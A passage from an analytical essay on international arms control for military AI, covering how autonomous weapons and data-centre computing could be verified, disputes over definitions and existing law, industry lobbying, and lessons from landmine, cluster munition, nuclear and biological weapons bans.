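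The example leaves out a lot, including third countries and the chance to respond next time. Still, it helps explain why Washington and Beijing could agree on an incident channel and human control of nuclear decisions but not on limits to their arsenals. Experience in war also suggests that states restrain themselves mainly when their enemies do. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

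### What could an inspector see?

Catching two out of three cheats would be difficult if the banned feature were software. An inspector could open up a drone and identify its camera, radio and warhead, but could not tell from the hardware whether it needs an operator's approval to attack. Two identical drones could even run the same program, with a setting that requires approval switched on in one and off in the other. Watching them in combat might not help, because an approved attack can look the same from the ground as an unapproved one.

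The inspector would therefore need to read the software, and the drone's owner would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises tanks can work out how to disguise them. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), any agreement with monitoring involves this trade-off between transparency and security. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future tools could confirm how a program behaves without revealing the program itself.

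Even if the owner agreed to an inspection and the software passed, the army could install a different version after the inspectors left, which is far quicker than building another missile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest fitting each weapon with a device that alerts inspectors to any software change, or fixing the code permanently in the hardware. But a routine update on the eve of a crisis could set off an alert that looked like proof of cheating, and an army could not easily repair a fault in permanent code.

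They also propose rules that do not depend on a weapon's software. States could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, much as some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Inspectors could enforce such a ban, but Russia and Ukraine have since built these drones by the million, so few armies would accept it. States could instead regulate behaviour that rivals can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships, but this would not work for AI inside a nuclear command bunker, where rivals cannot see what it does.

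Data centres are large and hard to move, which makes them easier to inspect. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a banned computation, unlike highly enriched uranium, leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one. Inspectors would therefore have to check the operator's account of what the chips had done.

1. Inspectors count the chips and monitor the entrances so that nobody can add or remove any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that states could set this up in under two years, and cites the inspection rules of START, a US-Soviet nuclear treaty, as a precedent.
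2. The operator hands over records of each training run, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. If the operator divided a run into 1,000 segments and falsified 50 of them, repeating just 22 would give inspectors a better than two-thirds chance of hitting a false one.
3. Inspectors compare the declared work with the electricity used. At full load, 30,000 chips that draw 700 watts each use 21 megawatts. If the operator declares work for only 20,000 chips and the meter still shows 21 megawatts, the other 10,000 are doing something.
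4. Governments look for data centres that nobody declared, using satellite images, spies and informants.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could cover these tasks. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two on devices outside them that intercept data or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually work alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the equipment, and an operator might write code to fool the repeated sample. The checks that rely on people could start sooner, though their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

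*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that, if these methods fail, the operator must switch off the chips and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles.

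Verification does not seem to be the main obstacle, because governments are closer to a treaty on drones than to one on data centres, which should be easier to inspect. They have a draft text on autonomous weapons but are not negotiating inspections of data centres. States have also banned blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions without inspectors. Poor verification seems to matter mostly when cheating would bring a large advantage, so it worsens the rivalry but does not explain much by itself. Better verification tools would still help if governments changed their minds, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls on the people who understand the technology to take a leading role.

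### Disagreement over definitions

In November 2017 Russia argued that defining autonomous weapons was too hard and not yet necessary, according to Defense One (2017). Russia later offered the UN its own definition, which covers only fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. The exception for ordnance could exclude the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, because it explodes on its target and is therefore a munition.

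Disagreement over definitions does not seem to be what is holding up a treaty on autonomous weapons, since the United States and Russia still opposed binding rules when a workable definition was available. The Pentagon has used its own definition since 2012 to decide which weapons need a senior review. More than 70 states accepted the Geneva draft, with its working definition, as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) said that this definition captured the general elements well, although the group wanted to delete "lethal" and worried that "identify" might narrow it.

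Governments can negotiate before they agree on a definition. In February 2007, 46 governments promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, but they had not settled which munitions those were. Fifteen months later they had a treaty with detailed exceptions. One exception covers weapons that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each submunition is above a minimum weight, can find a single target, and can disable itself if it fails.

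Careless wording can still ruin a rule. Before the First World War, states had banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany could argue that the chlorine it released from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was lawful. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. This is a serious problem for the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, which would subject most of them to conditions that commanders would have to interpret.

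### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the Geneva experts in a 2021 paper that the law of war applies fully to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, so on this view a new requirement for human control would mostly affect weapons that could comply with the law without it.

Requiring a human operator might even lead to more civilian deaths if a drone's software spared civilians more reliably than a tired operator would. Russia has argued that automation allows weapons to stay selective and accurate in fast-moving combat. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) made the related point that armies can use the technology to comply better with the law. American diplomats have also consistently opposed a single fixed standard of human control, according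 to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

Their caution has a good historical precedent. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and Germany stopped complying.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves gaps in accountability, as Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva experts, explained in a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint. If a drone that passed all its tests mistakes a family's tractor for a rocket launcher, neither the commander nor the programmer may have committed a war crime, because that generally requires intent or at least recklessness. A rule that somebody must watch the drone and be able to stop it would give a court a clear standard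 to apply.

The history of landmines also counts against the view that general rules are enough. The law forbade indiscriminate attacks long before 1997, but mines still killed and maimed thousands of civilians a year, and most governments decided they needed a specific ban.

A government that sincerely thinks existing law is sufficient should have little trouble accepting a text that restates it. Human Rights Watch complained that the first five paragraphs of the draft prohibitions largely restated existing law. The American record is mixed. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), US delegates said that "much more work can be done" on how the law applies, and in 2023 they proposed articles based on that law. But since 2025 the United States has rejected even voluntary texts. The argument that existing law is sufficient also can't explain the lack of international rules on frontier models, because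 the law of war does not require a company to test a model before releasing it.

### Industry influence

Companies have the most to gain from blocking rules on their own products, so industry influence should be easiest to find in laws on AI developers. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would help China. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which places lighter requirements on developers.

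The evidence that industry pressure prevents commitments is weaker for weapons. Klare thinks the American vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI reflected technology executives' claims that international controls threaten their work. That is plausible, but Russia has been the firmest opponent of a treaty without having AI companies of similar size or independence. The Pentagon also fought Anthropic because the company wanted more limits on military AI than the government did.

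Chinese companies have much less freedom than American ones to lobby their government, but Baker and colleagues report that Beijing also retreated from stricter AI proposals, amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Lobbyists in Washington therefore probably succeeded largely because officials already feared falling behind.

### Four earlier bans

Campaigners for an autonomous weapons treaty often cite weapons bans that states adopted despite opposition from major powers. The four bans below differ in which states joined and how much effect each ban had.

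| Weapon | Campaign or first proposal | Treaty | Parties | Notable states outside | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1992 | 1997 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | No routine inspections |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2008 | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Ukraine | No routine inspections |
| Nuclear weapons | 2007 | 2017 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Relies on the atomic energy agency |
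| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1972 | Nearly 190 | Israel, Egypt | None |

The campaign against landmines first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but in May 1996 the convention's parties agreed only to tighter restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

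The treaty on cluster munitions came about in a similar way. In November 2006, a CCW review conference declined to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, and they adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

Both treaties had some effect on states that stayed out. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But the United States had little need of either weapon at the time. It gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and mines in 2024, and Russia has used both heavily. Members evidently find a ban harder to keep when a neighbour outside it becomes dangerous. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions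 treaty.

The nuclear ban shows that a majority of states can start negotiations to ban a weapon without getting the states that own it to give it up. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), a campaigner's account, reports that the UN First Committee passed the resolution to begin negotiations on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Some delegates left the room to avoid voting. Ten days earlier, the United States had urged its NATO allies to oppose the resolution and boycott the negotiations. North Korea voted in favour but then stayed away from the negotiations. It has kept its weapons, as have the other eight nuclear-armed states.

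The Biological Weapons Convention did bring in the major powers. Britain proposed it in 1968, and the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones. But the treaty had no inspectors, and after joining, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. American opposition ended talks on an inspection system in 2001. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify the convention.

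The Soviet programme is a real example of the cheating in the first payoff table. Soviet leaders evidently thought they could gain an advantage without getting caught, so a binding treaty with broad membership did not stop them.

### A treaty without the main producers

In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots argued that if some states refused to join negotiations, those that "still value international law" should go ahead without them, in a conference open to every state. The General Assembly could call such a conference by majority vote, or a single government could invite willing states, as Canada and Norway did. After the November review conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW.

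Supporters could then write a stronger treaty. They could require human control without Russia's agreement, and adopt the Red Cross's proposal to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. Manufacturers in member states would have to follow the treaty, and foreign manufacturers would lose customers in those states. There is also reason to act soon, because armies may give up a weapon more easily before they rely on it, as Lamberth and Scharre note. The Associated Press reported in November that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts but not yet in large numbers.

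The United States, Russia, China and Israel would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Russia defends the CCW as the only legitimate forum for the discussion, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Joining would then leave a country that feared a Russian attack with the worst outcome, in which it gives up the weapons while Russia builds them. The five states that left the mine treaty are unlikely to accept that. Lamberth and Scharre argue that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it succeeds, compared with the fear that enemies will answer a violation in kind.

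The mine precedent is also weaker than it looks. Photographs of injured children and unexploded mines helped campaigners shame governments that had never signed the treaty. A drone strike leaves wreckage and victims too, but they don't show whether a person approved the attack, and the army responsible can say that somebody did.

These are good reasons to expect little from the main producers at first, but the realistic alternative to a treaty without them is two more years of talks that any one of them can block. A treaty among a hundred states would at least bind those states, and others could join later. China and France stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years before joining in 1992. The treaty would have a better chance if it simply banned autonomous weapons that target people and did not restrict missile defences, which armies depend on and which pose less danger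 to civilians. Its members could keep working with the major powers on accident prevention, which can benefit even rivals.
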